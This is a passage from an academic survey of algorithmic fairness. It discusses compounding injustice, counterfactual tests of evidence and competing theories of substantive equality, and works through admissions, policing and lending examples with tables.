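The algorithm violates separation, predictive parity and demographic parity, even though the base rates are equal and the impossibility result does not apply. This happens because of inframarginality: most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B have close to even odds. Of the eleven criteria Hedden examines, only calibration within groups is left as a possible requirement of fairness, which rules out Hinsch's test of equal predictive values. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* would give up calibration too, on the grounds that we do not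 consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased when it lacks calibration.

Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has oppressed people for being in room B and the room does not affect how a coin lands. But one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require meeting that criterion. A violation can still be evidence that something is wrong. When using an algorithm has unjust effects, Hedden thinks the fault may lie in society or in the decision, and the best remedy may be reparations, criminal justice reform or a different threshold. He compares this to a city that charges people for driving at rush hour. If the charge falls hardest on the poor, the city can keep the charge and cut their income tax.

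Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that coins are a special case because anyone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times. A court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly to measure the risk, so developers estimate it from similar people. Viganò and colleagues hold that people have a right to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. Predictions based on other people's data conflict with this right, so fairness may require such predictions to meet extra conditions, such as equal error rates.

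This reply leaves room for a requirement of equal error rates in cases like COMPAS. But Hedden's second version of his example is harder to answer. He takes any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour from people's features, and sorts the people into rooms at random. Error rates may again differ between the rooms, and again nobody is treated unfairly because of the room they are in. The right to individual treatment does not explain the policing pair very well either. A forecast, unlike footage of what a particular person did, relies on what other people did earlier. But police also rely on other people's past crimes when they post extra officers at a busy railway station, and few would call that unfair.

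Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, think the coin example is misleading because it leaves out everything that could make a prediction unjust. It has no history of injustice and nothing at stake, and the gap in performance is an innocent statistical artefact. If the game ran for many rounds with real gains and losses, and the people in one room were already oppressed, the gap would start to look unfair.

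Lazar and Stone propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Suppose a medical model is right about 95% of white patients and 80% of Black patients, and better training data would change these figures to 94% and 90%. The original model would be unjust under this principle. If the same improvement for Black patients lowered accuracy for white patients by 30 points, the original model might satisfy the principle, but the word "disproportionate" does not specify how much loss is acceptable for a given gain.

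"From Formal Fairness to Substantive Equality in Algorithmic Decision-Making" argues that the injustice is worse when the reason for a gap between groups is more objectionable or the organisation behind the model is more powerful. One example is exam-monitoring software that works less well for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are built around lighter skin as the norm. The paper argues that engineers should take responsibility for how well a model performs and leave the decisions to people with the authority to make them. Engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process.

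A perfectly accurate model always satisfies this principle, because nobody can make it more accurate. Lazar and Stone therefore give a reason to object to poor predictions about disadvantaged people, but not to accurate predictions of their disadvantage. Loi and colleagues rightly object that the principle does not distinguish the two policing systems, since both operate in the same unjust society. But if the camera system recognised Black faces less reliably than white ones, as some facial recognition software has, Lazar and Stone could object to it even if the forecasts had no such defect.

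### A duty not to compound injustice

*Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, by the legal scholar Hellman (2020), deals directly with accurate predictions. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data wrong, as when sexist managers underrate women, from injustice whose effects the data correctly record, as when a worker lacks skills because the state underfunded her school. She expects the first problem to shrink as organisations collect better data, which makes the second more important.

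Hellman answers the second question with a duty not to *compound* injustice. A person or institution compounds an earlier injustice by using it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for an action that makes the harm worse or more lasting. In her main example, Amy's partner abuses her, which raises her risk of dying in the coming year. A life insurer that charges Amy more prices that risk correctly, but it also uses the abuse as its reason and adds financial harm to the physical harm.

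The duty also covers an employer who turns away Aliyah, whose poor school left her without the skills the job requires. The employer's reason is her lack of skills rather than her schooling, but Hellman counts that lack as an immediate effect of the injustice. The employer chose the hiring criteria knowing that schools are unequal, so it bears some responsibility for deepening the harm. By contrast, a trader who opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery compounds the injustice only if the robbery or its effects are the reason for opening there.

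Better data may not help an institution avoid compounding past injustice. Hellman describes a lender that stops relying on income because it knows that discrimination has lowered Black applicants' pay. Its new model uses credit history, health and marital status. Employers have repeatedly rejected one applicant, Darnell, because of his race, and that discrimination may have affected all three of these as well. The developers would have to look specifically for predictors that past injustice has affected less.

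Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, and other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone can justifiably leave an abusive partner even if the partner is abusive because he was abused himself. In hiring and lending, the duty to avoid compounding injustice may help only applicants who fall just short of qualifying. Hellman thinks that the duty should prevail in Amy's case and that insurers should spread the cost across all their customers. Because an insurer that did so alone might lose business, she thinks a law may be necessary. By a 2015 count she cites, 42 American states had banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

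An institution often cannot be sure that injustice caused the trait it is using. Hellman says it should act on the best evidence it has, and that the reason against using the trait weakens as the link to injustice becomes less likely. She also leaves open whether there is a similar duty not to compound bad luck. She imagines Brett, a prisoner seeking parole whose father and brother are in prison. Many people would hesitate to count his family against him, even if nobody had wronged him.

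According to Loi and colleagues, Hellman's duty does not distinguish the two policing systems, because both respond to crime that injustice helped to cause and both add to the burdens of people living nearby. But Hellman can reply that a victim of a crime in progress needs help immediately, which is a stronger reason to send officers than a forecast that something may happen. Both systems may compound injustice, but the camera system has a better justification.

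### Looking at the future instead of the past

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees with Hellman that accurate decisions can be objectionable. He thinks the main objection is to their effects on society, rather than to how the people affected came to be disadvantaged. In his view, inequality does special harm when it follows visible social lines such as race or gender, and he calls this *patterned inequality*.

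One reason it can be wrong is that stereotypes can be self-fulfilling. If employers treat race as a rough guide to skill, Black workers have less reason to invest in training, and the correlation between race and skill grows stronger. Segregation adds to the damage, because people who lose out live near and depend on others who have also lost out. Stigma then makes the public less sympathetic to them. As an example, Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

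These harms would be just as bad if no past wrong had caused the pattern, so Eidelson does not need to trace anyone's disadvantage to one. His objection would also apply to an employer who knew exactly how well every applicant would perform. Imperfect prediction makes matters worse, because disadvantaged people who would do well often look less promising in advance. An employer who picks the applicants who seem most likely to succeed will pass over many of them.

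Eidelson then separates Hellman's duty from other moral concerns and asks what is left of it. One such concern is for people who are badly off through no fault of their own. Charging Amy more is troubling partly because she has already suffered, but the same would be true if she had suffered from an illness. Another concern is that someone who profits from an injustice can seem to accept it, as an insurer may when it treats domestic abuse as just another pricing factor.

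Eidelson imagines a state that decides on early release using a personality test for violent tendencies. Child abuse makes some people more violent, and the test detects the tendency whatever its cause. The state denies release to a man who would have passed if nobody had abused him. He sees no special wrong in this. He thinks the state owes the man what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally dangerous and equally responsible for his situation.

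The case is difficult for Hellman because the state uses an effect of the abuse and makes the victim's life worse. She maintains that this is wrong in itself and, as Eidelson reports, suggests that their intuitions may simply differ. Eidelson's account also covers cases that hers does not. For example, a minimum height for prison guards excludes more women than men. Hellman's duty does not apply, because injustice is not the reason women are shorter, but the rule can still help keep women out of a traditionally male occupation.

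Eidelson's account also has a drawback. His main objection is that hiring in this way is bad for society, whereas Aliyah might say that the employer wronged her. His objection also depends on what the alternative would achieve. Like Wachter and colleagues, he accepts that looser lending could deepen inequality if many new borrowers defaulted, and in that case he would favour the stricter criteria.

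The same applies to the two policing systems. Extra patrols based on forecasts might deepen racial inequality more than visits after reported crimes do, or they might reduce it by protecting residents from violence. If the two systems had the same effects, Eidelson's objection would give no reason to prefer the cameras.

### Treating like cases alike

Hellman and Eidelson accept that a decision can treat equally qualified people the same and still be objectionable. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that such a decision may not actually treat like cases alike. If so, the procedure is unjust as well as the outcome.

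Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts default very accurately. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. D has the same credit risk but has not faced comparable injustice. The algorithm treats all four alike because it compares only their risk. They think a fair comparison must also include how injustice contributed to that risk, which would be a reason to treat A, B and C differently from D.

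In statistical terms, structural injustice is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the information the algorithm uses and the outcome it predicts. Redlining affects where people live and how easily they can repay a loan, so a person's address predicts default. The predictions stay accurate as long as the injustice continues, but if conditions improved, the address would no longer predict default.

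Removing race from the data does not help, because other columns, even a neighbourhood's average temperature, can stand in for it. Formerly redlined districts are hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees. Removing race also makes it harder for the lender to find out how far injustice affects the results.

More sophisticated mathematics does not settle who counts as alike either. Dwork and colleagues proposed that people who are similar for the task at hand should have similar chances of each outcome. For two people x and y, this requires

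D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible decisions about x, D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and d measures how different the two people are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart on the scale d, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Someone must choose d before anyone can apply the formula. If d measures only credit risk, A and D are identical. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think that choosing it well takes moral and political judgement, which only people can supply. They want decision-makers to gather more information and avoid hasty conclusions when an algorithm's results are uncertain.

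This explains why equal treatment by risk can be contested, but it does not settle what the lender should do. If the lender approved A's application and rejected D's, A could buy a home, but her chance of default would be the same. D could object that he poses no greater risk than she does. The lender might reply that it owes A some allowance for what she has suffered. That is close to Hellman's duty and raises the same question of how much weight the duty should have.

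Under this approach, both policing systems should be used with caution, since neither takes account of why crime clusters where it does. The forecasts may require more caution because they are less certain than footage of a crime, but this difference would disappear if they became reliable enough.

### Would the evidence survive without the injustice?

Loi and colleagues think the two systems differ in what makes their evidence informative. Evidence E is informative about an outcome O when it changes the probability of O, so that P(O | E) differs from P(O). Their test is whether E would still be informative about O in a similar world without the relevant injustice. They call this the *Counterfactual Independence Principle*.

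To apply the test, an institution first identifies the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome. If that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, the institution imagines a nearby world without the injustice and considers whether the connection would still hold. For example, past crime in a segregated district predicts future crime because redlining led to disinvestment, poor schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty. Loi and colleagues expect that crime would be spread more evenly without redlining and segregation, so its past locations would be much less useful for predicting future ones. Forecasts based on those locations therefore fail the test. Camera footage of a robbery passes because the camera would record the robbery in any society.

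Some forecasts pass the test. Thieves go to busy stations because crowds are distracted and carry valuables, which would also be true in a just society. A run of burglaries on one street over several nights likewise gives the police a good reason to watch it. These examples are a problem for broader criticisms of prediction, such as Mayson's (2019) argument in *Bias In, Bias Out* that any method of prediction in a racially stratified world will project past inequality into the future. That argument would explain why the forecasts seem worse than the cameras, but not why a forecast about a station seems acceptable.

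The test also differs from causal definitions of fairness, under which an algorithm is unfair if changing a person's race would change its output. Both policing systems are unfair under these definitions, because race has influenced where people live and therefore where the police go. Critics object that nobody can change a person's race while holding everything else fixed, since race affects schooling, work and much else. Loi and colleagues avoid that problem by imagining a change in an unjust practice, such as redlining, rather than in anyone's race.

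The distinctions can be subtle in health care. Suppose doctors have too little of a drug and want to give it to the patients it will help most.

| Reason the drug is less likely to help | Would it still predict a poor result in a just society? | Response Loi and colleagues favour |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant affects how the body processes the drug | Yes | Take it into account |
| The patient has diabetes, partly because of unjust living conditions | Yes, because the drug works less well in people with diabetes | Take it into account, and address the causes of diabetes elsewhere |
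| The patient has a low income or unstable housing and may miss appointments or be unable to store the drug | No | Provide transport, housing or other help so that the treatment can work |

In the last two cases, refusing treatment would compound injustice in Hellman's sense. The cases differ because transport can help a patient attend appointments, but no support at that stage will make the drug work as well in someone with diabetes.

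An institution need not discard evidence that fails the test. Loi and colleagues advise more caution when using such evidence leads to punishment or other burdens, but they see the failure as an extra reason to use it to help people. If injustice has made diabetes more common in some communities, a health service should direct prevention programmes there. A city could respond to crime forecasts with better street lighting or community mediation instead of more searches. By the same reasoning, Wisconsin's dropout warnings would be a good basis for extra support even if they depended on unjust differences between schools.

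This fits Green's complaint that courts respond to risk with detention when they could respond with support. But it is not always clear whether an intervention helps or punishes. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that residents may experience the same police presence as protection or as surveillance, depending on how officers behave.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe the just world. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only reasonable confidence about what it would be like. In a society without segregation, eyewitnesses could still describe a fleeing suspect, but postcodes would probably stop predicting who repays a loan. Criminal history, which matters far more to courts, is a harder case. Loi and colleagues think it could lose its predictive value in a just world, because discriminatory policing affects the records and unjust conditions continue to push people towards crime.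 Eidelson thinks it would surely still predict reoffending there.

Evidence can also lose only part of its value. Suppose a street's record of violence raises the chance of a violent crime there this week from 2% to 10%, but would raise it only from 2% to 4% in a society without redlining. Loi and colleagues' test is whether the evidence would remain informative, and this record would pass. Yet they say that past crime data fail because their value depends at least partly on unjust policies, and by that standard the record would fail.

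The test also permits much of what concerns critics of accurate prediction. Suppose a lender stops using postcodes and considers applicants' savings instead. People with little saved would find it harder to keep up with payments in almost any society, so savings pass the test. If Black applicants have less saved because of past discrimination, the lender may still turn away many of the same people. Eidelson's personality test also passes, because a violent disposition would predict violence even in a world without child abuse. Loi and colleagues allow that other moral considerations can count against evidence that passes. They could therefore still object to the lender's decisions, but they would have to rely on something like Hellman's duty or Eidelson's concern about patterned inequality.

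## What kinds of equality have been proposed instead?

Hellman and Eidelson explain why acting on accurate evidence of disadvantage can be wrong, but an institution also needs to know what to aim for. Critics of formal fairness usually propose "substantive equality", a term for several theories that imply different decisions in the same case.

Suppose a university has 182 places and 2,000 applicants, half of them Black and half white. It admits those with the highest test scores. Most of the Black applicants went to underfunded schools, which fully explains why their scores average 500 while white applicants' average 600. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. With a cut-off of 700 for everyone, the university admits 159 white students and 23 Black students. It satisfies formal equality because it treats applicants with equal scores equally.

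Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, use a similar example to separate Fishkin's fair contest from *fair life chances*, which people have if their lifetime prospects do not depend on things like race or their parents' wealth. Even when a contest is fair, life chances can be unfair before and after it. Families with money can buy their children better preparation for the test, and the winners then get training that helps them win the next contest.

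Part of the gap might come from the contest itself. Fishkin describes a "formal-plus" approach, which adds points for any group whose later performance the test underestimates. If Black students did as well at university as white students who had scored 50 points higher, a 50-point bonus would correct the error. Arif Khan and colleagues think the SAT, the American admissions test, underestimates less privileged students, but their evidence is a gap in scores, which does not show that the test mispredicts performance. If the test is accurate, formal-plus adds no points, however unequal the schools are.

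### Talent, effort and circumstance

The philosopher John Rawls's principle of *fair equality of opportunity* holds that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, wherever in society they were born. On this view, the wrong happened years before the application, when equally gifted children went to unequal schools, and the remedy is better schools. Since schooling explains the whole gap between the two groups' averages in the example, equal schools would close it, and a single cut-off would then admit similar numbers from each group.

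Rawls ranks fair equality of opportunity below basic liberties but above the *difference principle*, which allows social inequalities only if they do the most for the least advantaged. A government therefore could not justify unequal schools by showing that they raised the incomes of the poor.

Rawls's principle is about how a society should arrange its institutions, so it gives an admissions officer little guidance while schools are still unequal. Arif Khan and colleagues suggest that a university could apply it by treating applicants at the same percentile of their own group as equally talented and admitting them on the same terms. The university would then give admitted students from worse schools tutoring and scholarships, so that they are as likely as their classmates to succeed at the next stage.

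According to Arneson (1999), *luck egalitarians* aim to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. They distinguish *brute luck*, such as being born in a poor school district, from *option luck*, which results from a risk someone chose to take. They consider inequalities just if they follow from people's choices and unjust if they follow from brute luck.

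The economist John Roemer turned this idea into a procedure. He sorts people into *types* who share the same circumstances and measures each person's effort by their rank within the type. If race defines the types, the university should admit the top 9.1% of each group. A Black applicant who scored 650, at the 93rd percentile of Black applicants, would be admitted, while a white applicant who scored 720, at the 88th percentile of white applicants, would not.

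| Admission rule | Cut-off for Black applicants | Cut-off for white applicants | Black students admitted | White students admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 700 | 700 | 23 | 159 |
| 50-point bonus (formal-plus) | about 662 | about 712 | 52 | 130 |
| Rank within group (Roemer) | about 633 | about 733 | 91 | 91 |

Roemer's rule satisfies demographic parity here only because race alone defines the types. If school funding and family income defined them instead, a white applicant from an underfunded school would get the same allowance as a Black applicant from that school. A Black applicant from an expensive private school would get none.

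Rank within a type is also an imperfect measure of effort, since a gifted student who does little work can outrank a hard-working one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* points out that a person's effort might be inseparable from their talent. This is a bigger problem for luck egalitarians than for Rawls, because his principle lets talent affect who wins a position, while a strict luck egalitarian counts talent as another form of brute luck.

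### Fairness metrics as theories of opportunity

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* that these theories are already present in common fairness metrics. The researchers compare a, what a person actually receives, with d, what the person should receive given only the things they can be held responsible for. The difference, u = a − d, is an undeserved gain or loss. In their model, Rawls's principle requires that people with the same d face the same distribution of u, whatever their group.

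Let a be the model's decision Ŷ and d the recorded outcome Y, such as whether a student would graduate. Among people with the same Y, the difference Ŷ − Y varies only if the decision does. The requirement then becomes separation, meaning that people with the same outcome must have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. If everyone deserves the same, d is constant and the requirement becomes demographic parity.

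Heidari and colleagues connect equal predictive values with luck egalitarianism by using the prediction to represent what a person deserves. This is sometimes plausible. For example, the law holds drunk drivers equally accountable for the risk they create, even though luck largely determines which of them crash.

Arif Khan and colleagues rank the same metrics much lower, treating calibration and predictive parity as formal and equal error rates as formal-plus. The disagreement is about what the label measures. Separation would match Rawls's principle if the university's graduation records showed what each applicant deserved, but they don't, because whether a student graduates also depends on their schooling. Heidari and colleagues themselves warn that labels can carry past injustice, and that separation is a valid test of equal opportunity only after someone has checked for this.

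The match with luck egalitarianism is weaker still. Roemer ranks people within their type to cancel out differences between types. Heidari and colleagues allow only two ranks, accepted and rejected, which don't cancel out those differences. A model that admits 159 white and 23 Black applicants can have equal predictive values, as long as admitted students in both groups are equally likely to graduate and rejected applicants in both groups would have been equally likely to graduate. Roemer's rule would admit 91 of each.

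Michele Loi worked on that mapping and has since helped to revise it. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that group metrics do not test whether a distribution is just. Somebody first has to decide how benefits should be distributed among individuals, and the metrics then show whether departures from that ideal fall more heavily on one group. So a university can spread its mistakes evenly across groups while applying an unjust standard.

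Arif Khan and colleagues also give the impossibility result a moral interpretation. They associate predictive parity with rewarding past achievement and equal error rates with estimating future success, and they think the two conflict because people lack fair life chances. This is too simple, since both criteria compare the same predictions with the same later outcomes, and neither is more about the past than the other. Base rates can also differ without any injustice, as they do for breast cancer in women and men.

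### Equality as a relationship

Theories of equal opportunity suit cases in which people compete for something good. Arif Khan and colleagues accept this limit. People don't compete to go to jail, so the researchers can apply their framework to COMPAS only by imagining that the scores decide who gets help such as counselling.

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argues that egalitarians should stop trying to correct luck and aim instead "to end oppression, which by definition is socially imposed." Her main objections to luck egalitarianism are that it abandons people who lose the conditions of a free life through their own bad choices, makes people claim help on the ground that they are inferior, and requires the state to judge how responsibly people have lived.

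Anderson calls her alternative *democratic equality*. Under it, people are equal when nobody dominates, exploits or excludes anyone else, and when each accepts a duty to justify their actions to the others. Throughout their lives, citizens need effective access to enough *capabilities* to function as human beings, as participants in the economy and as citizens. Capabilities are the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is really able to do or be. The ones citizens need include shelter, an education that develops their talents, and the ability to appear in public without shame. Having enough does not always mean having an equal amount. In the United States, for example, everyone needs to be able to read English, but few people need a doctorate in literature.

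Anderson's essay does not discuss university admissions, but the theory has fairly clear implications for them. Under the theory, schools are unjust if they leave Black pupils, including those who never apply to university, without the education they need to take part in society as equals. The theory also gives a reason to object if the university supplies most of the country's judges and executives and hardly any of its students are Black. It does not require the university to admit 91 students from each group. A form that made Black applicants prove how badly off they had been would be open to Anderson's objection about inferiority.

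Zhang, in *Affirmative Algorithms*, applies democratic equality to pretrial risk tools and concludes that they should give Black defendants lower scores. Detention damages the capabilities people need in all three of Anderson's roles. It leads to convictions and lost jobs, as Green also describes, exposes people to violence and illness, and makes it hard to vote. Zhang cites evidence that detained defendants plead guilty almost three times as fast as others.

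Detention also harms people other than the defendant. Where many people are already in jail, each further detention puts more strain on families and on the networks through which neighbours find work. Majority-Black neighbourhoods have higher incarceration rates, so Zhang argues that the same rate of wrongful detention does more damage there. On this argument, equal error rates aren't enough, and even a court that could predict perfectly should release some Black defendants who would commit minor offences.

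The effect would depend on the size of the adjustment. In Kasy and Abebe's simulation, lowering Black defendants' COMPAS scores by one point reduced their average time in jail by only about four days. Releasing more people could also put the public at risk. Zhang replies that detention makes later offending more likely, as Green also notes, and that only 1% of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C., went on to commit a violent offence. But courts had chosen to release those defendants, and people released only because of a lowered score would probably be riskier.

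Race is also a rough proxy for the harm that concerns Zhang, which depends on how many people in a neighbourhood are already in jail. A white defendant from a heavily incarcerated neighbourhood seems to have the same claim to a lower score. Zhang accepts that the adjustment should vary with local incarceration rates and might extend to other communities. Zhang also accepts that abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer than any adjustment.

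Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, use a simple model of a hiring market to show how standard metrics can miss unequal relationships. In their model, a firm offers a worker only low wages because it believes other firms would treat the worker just as badly. The firm need not be prejudiced, and the worker may be as skilled as people who earn more. They show that neither separation nor demographic parity rules this out, since firms can treat all workers equally badly.

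### Difference, stigma and hierarchy

Zhang's remedy treats Black and white defendants differently, which raises what the legal scholar Martha Minow calls the *dilemma of difference*. Ignoring a difference can leave a disadvantaged group worse off, but recognising it can mark the group as inferior. The university admits 23 Black students if it ignores race, but if it sets a lower cut-off for Black applicants, classmates and employers may doubt the ability of every Black student.

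The American "Ban the Box" campaign shows how ignoring a difference can go wrong. It aimed to stop employers from asking about criminal records when they first screened applicants. Arif Khan and colleagues cite field studies in which employers who could not see the records made assumptions based on race instead, which disadvantaged young Black men without records.

Minow traces the dilemma to an unstated norm. Black applicants look "different" only because the university treats applicants from well-funded schools as normal and designs its test and first-year courses around them. If it taught introductory material to every student, it could help those whose schools had covered less without singling anyone out. MacKinnon makes a related point about sex in *Difference and Dominance*. Men are the standard whether women seek the same treatment by showing they are like men or different treatment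 by showing they are unlike them.

The legal scholar Sandra Fredman's account covers both stigma and unstated norms. In *Gender Equality and Human Rights*, Fredman and Goldblatt (2015) give substantive equality four aims: to redress disadvantage, to counter stigma and violence, to transform institutions, and to give people a voice. For the university, these could mean scholarships, action against racial harassment, a redesigned test and curriculum, and a say in admissions policy for Black students and their communities.

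In *Substantive equality revisited*, Fredman (2016) argues against reducing these aims to a single formula such as dignity. Albertyn and Fredman criticise South African courts in *Equality beyond dignity* for tending to do this. A university could treat every rejected applicant with great respect and still admit only 23 Black students.

MacKinnon's view of inequality as hierarchy implies an objection to any list of aims like Fredman's, because on that view stigma, poverty and exclusion are only effects of the hierarchy. The university could make some progress on all four aims while white applicants kept their dominant position. The list also does not settle what to do when two aims conflict, as when a lower cut-off redresses disadvantage but adds to stigma. By MacKinnon's standard, the better policy would be the one that does more to weaken the hierarchy. That is hard to measure, though,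 while Fredman's four aims give the university specific things to check.

### More than one route

Fishkin objects instead that too much depends on getting into the university at all. He develops this objection from the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of a society in which only warriors have wealth and esteem, and a contest decides who becomes one. If this society raised all its children in identical warrior academies from birth, the contest would be fair, but a child with a gift for scholarship or crafts would still have no way to flourish.

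Fishkin therefore proposes *opportunity pluralism*, in which a society values many kinds of success, offers several routes to each, and has no single authority controlling them. He uses the term *bottleneck* for a narrow place through which people must pass. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects and the more strictly it excludes those who fail. Whether it is legitimate depends on whether there is a good reason for it.

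On this view, the university should accept evidence of ability besides the test and admit people later in life. Employers should stop asking for a degree where the job does not need one. These changes would be worth making even if every school were equally good.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to algorithms, whose decisions often form chains. A school's decision affects a university's, which affects an employer's. Suppose Black applicants pass each of three stages at 80% of the rate for white applicants. They will then pass all three at only about 51% of the white rate (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Someone who audited a single stage would see a much smaller gap.

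Different institutions can also make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service. Suppose five universities each wrongly reject one in ten capable applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject only one capable applicant in 100,000, but if they share a model, all five reject the same one in ten, even though each university is equally accurate in both cases.

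Jain and colleagues argue that severe bottlenecks deserve attention first, even when they are legitimate. They want many different kinds of people to have several chances at things those people value. Using different models helps only if different people get through, and a single model that makes some choices at random could have the same effect. But relaxing a severe bottleneck can do harm, as it could to patients if the bottleneck is a licensing exam for surgeons. New routes may also do little for Black applicants if wealthy families can prepare their children for all of them.

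### Where the theories conflict

The theories disagree about an applicant who went to a good school but did little work there. A luck egalitarian would say this applicant has no complaint about being rejected. Anderson could agree that the university need not admit the applicant, but she would insist that the applicant still have access to enough education to live as an equal. Fishkin would want other routes to remain open, because a choice made at sixteen should not determine the rest of someone's life.

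Rawls compares people who are equally willing to use their talents, but a bad school can make its pupils less willing to work. Roemer's method partly solves this problem because it ranks effort within a type, so if everyone at the school works less, their ranks stay the same. But under his method, a pupil who works less than classmates because a parent is sick is still held responsible, unless the definition of the type includes that circumstance.

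The theories also differ on whether the university should aim for equal admission rates. Roemer's method produces them automatically, because it assumes that no type deserves more than another. Under Rawls's principle, we would expect equal rates if schools were fair and talent and ambition were spread evenly. MacKinnon sees a gap in admissions as a sign of hierarchy, but closing it would not prove that the hierarchy had gone, since Black students might still face harassment on campus or earn less than white students after graduating. Anderson can accept unequal rates as long as everyone has what they need to stand as an equal.

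These differences affect who gets a university place. A university with one place left might have to choose between a white applicant from an underfunded school and a Black applicant from a rich family and an excellent school. A luck egalitarian who defines types by schooling and income would favour the white applicant. Someone who aims to weaken racial hierarchy has a reason to favour the Black applicant, who may face racial stigma despite the family's money. If the university uses a model to make this choice, it has to decide between the two theories before it can say what the model should correct for.

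## Can substantive equality be built into a model?

A university that has chosen among these theories still has to apply its choice to admissions decisions. Researchers have proposed several ways to build a substantive aim into the model. Some methods constrain how often each group receives a favourable decision, while others estimate what would have happened in a fairer world. All of them rely on assumptions about how the inequality arose or how people will respond, and a wrong assumption can hurt the people the method is meant to help.

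### Demographic parity with and without conditions

Demographic parity is the simplest candidate, since even a perfect predictor can fail it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, describe violations by comparing the people an institution refuses with those it accepts. Let D be a group's share of the people refused and S its share of the people accepted. There is a demographic disparity against the group when

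D > S

They recommend a conditional version, *conditional demographic disparity*, which makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute z, such as their grades:

D_z > S_z

They illustrate the difference with old data on graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Across six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants but only 32% of admitted ones. The table gives the figures for each department.

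| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 313 of 520 (60%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,158 of 2,651 (44%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

About half the men and 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If z is the department and each department is weighted by its number of applicants, women make up on average 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, so the disparity against women disappears.

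The disparity should disappear only if the choice of department is an acceptable explanation for it. If the university funded fewer places in the subjects women preferred, conditioning on department would hide the effect of that policy.

In the earlier example of a university with a single cut-off of 700, the measured disparity depends on z. With no condition, there is a large disparity against Black applicants. If z is the test score, there is none, because applicants with equal scores get the same decision. The same measure can therefore express either demographic parity or formal equality. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of conditions to courts and want the statistic used as evidence rather than as a verdict.

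### Separate thresholds and their later effects

Developers can achieve parity by giving each group its own threshold, as the rank-within-group rule did for the university. This requires the institution to know each person's group, and the law may forbid it. It can also harm the group with the lower threshold.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study that harm with a model of lending. Let ρ be an applicant's chance of repaying. The bank's average profit on a loan and the average change in the borrower's credit score are:

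profit = u₊ρ + u₋(1 − ρ)

change in score = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

Here u₊ and c₊ are the gains from repayment, and u₋ and c₋ are the losses from default, written as negative numbers. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, while the borrower's score rises by 50 points or falls by 100. The bank profits on average if the chance of repayment is above 80%, but the borrower's score rises on average if the chance is above two thirds. Group a, the disadvantaged group, has 100 applicants, and group b has 900.

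| Chance of repaying | Bank's average profit per loan | Average change in score per loan | Applicants in group a | Applicants in group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $500 | +35 | 10 | 450 |
| 70% | −$500 | +5 | 30 | 270 |
| 30% | −$2,500 | −55 | 60 | 180 |

The next table shows the results when the bank maximizes profit under each rule. Equal opportunity requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay.

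| Rule | Loans to group a | Loans to group b | Bank's profit | Average change in score, group a | Average change in score, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10 | 450 | $230,000 | +3.5 | +17.5 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 450 | $190,000 | −0.5 | +17.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 40 | 450 | $215,000 | +5.0 | +17.5 |

Under demographic parity, the bank lends to half of each group, because refusing good borrowers in the larger group would cost it more than making risky loans in group a. Ten of the loans in group a go to people with a 30% chance of repaying. Those ten loans lower the group's total score by 550 points, more than the 500 points gained from the other forty. Liu and colleagues call this *active harm*, since the group's average score falls. Under equal opportunity, the bank does not make those ten loans, and group a benefits more than it does under unconstrained lending.

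Other numbers would give a different ranking. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. They also find that parity is less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chance of repaying. If the ten riskiest borrowers really had a 70% chance of repaying, the same fifty loans would raise group a's average score by 5.5 points.

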